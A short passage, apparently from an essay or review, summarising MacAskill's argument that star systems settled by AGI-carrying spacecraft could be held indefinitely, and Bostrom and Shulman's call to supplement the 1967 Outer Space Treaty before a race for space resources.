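MacAskill also suggests that a star system would be so much easier to defend than to attack that its first settlers could keep it indefinitely. He thinks spacecraft carrying AGI and tiny robots could leave for other stars soon after an intelligence explosion. The fastest spacecraft so far, NASA's Parker Solar Probe, would take more than 6,000 years to cover the distance to the nearest star at its top speed. If he is right about defence, each system could become a sovereign territory safer than any state on Earth has been. Under a first-come, first-served rule, the groups that were most powerful when settlement began could keep nearly all the territory there is.

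The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids states to claim territory in space but has no procedure for dividing up resources that private companies might want. Bostrom and Shulman want governments to supplement it before anyone can race for those resources, because a society that reached them first could soon grow large enough to overpower the rest.
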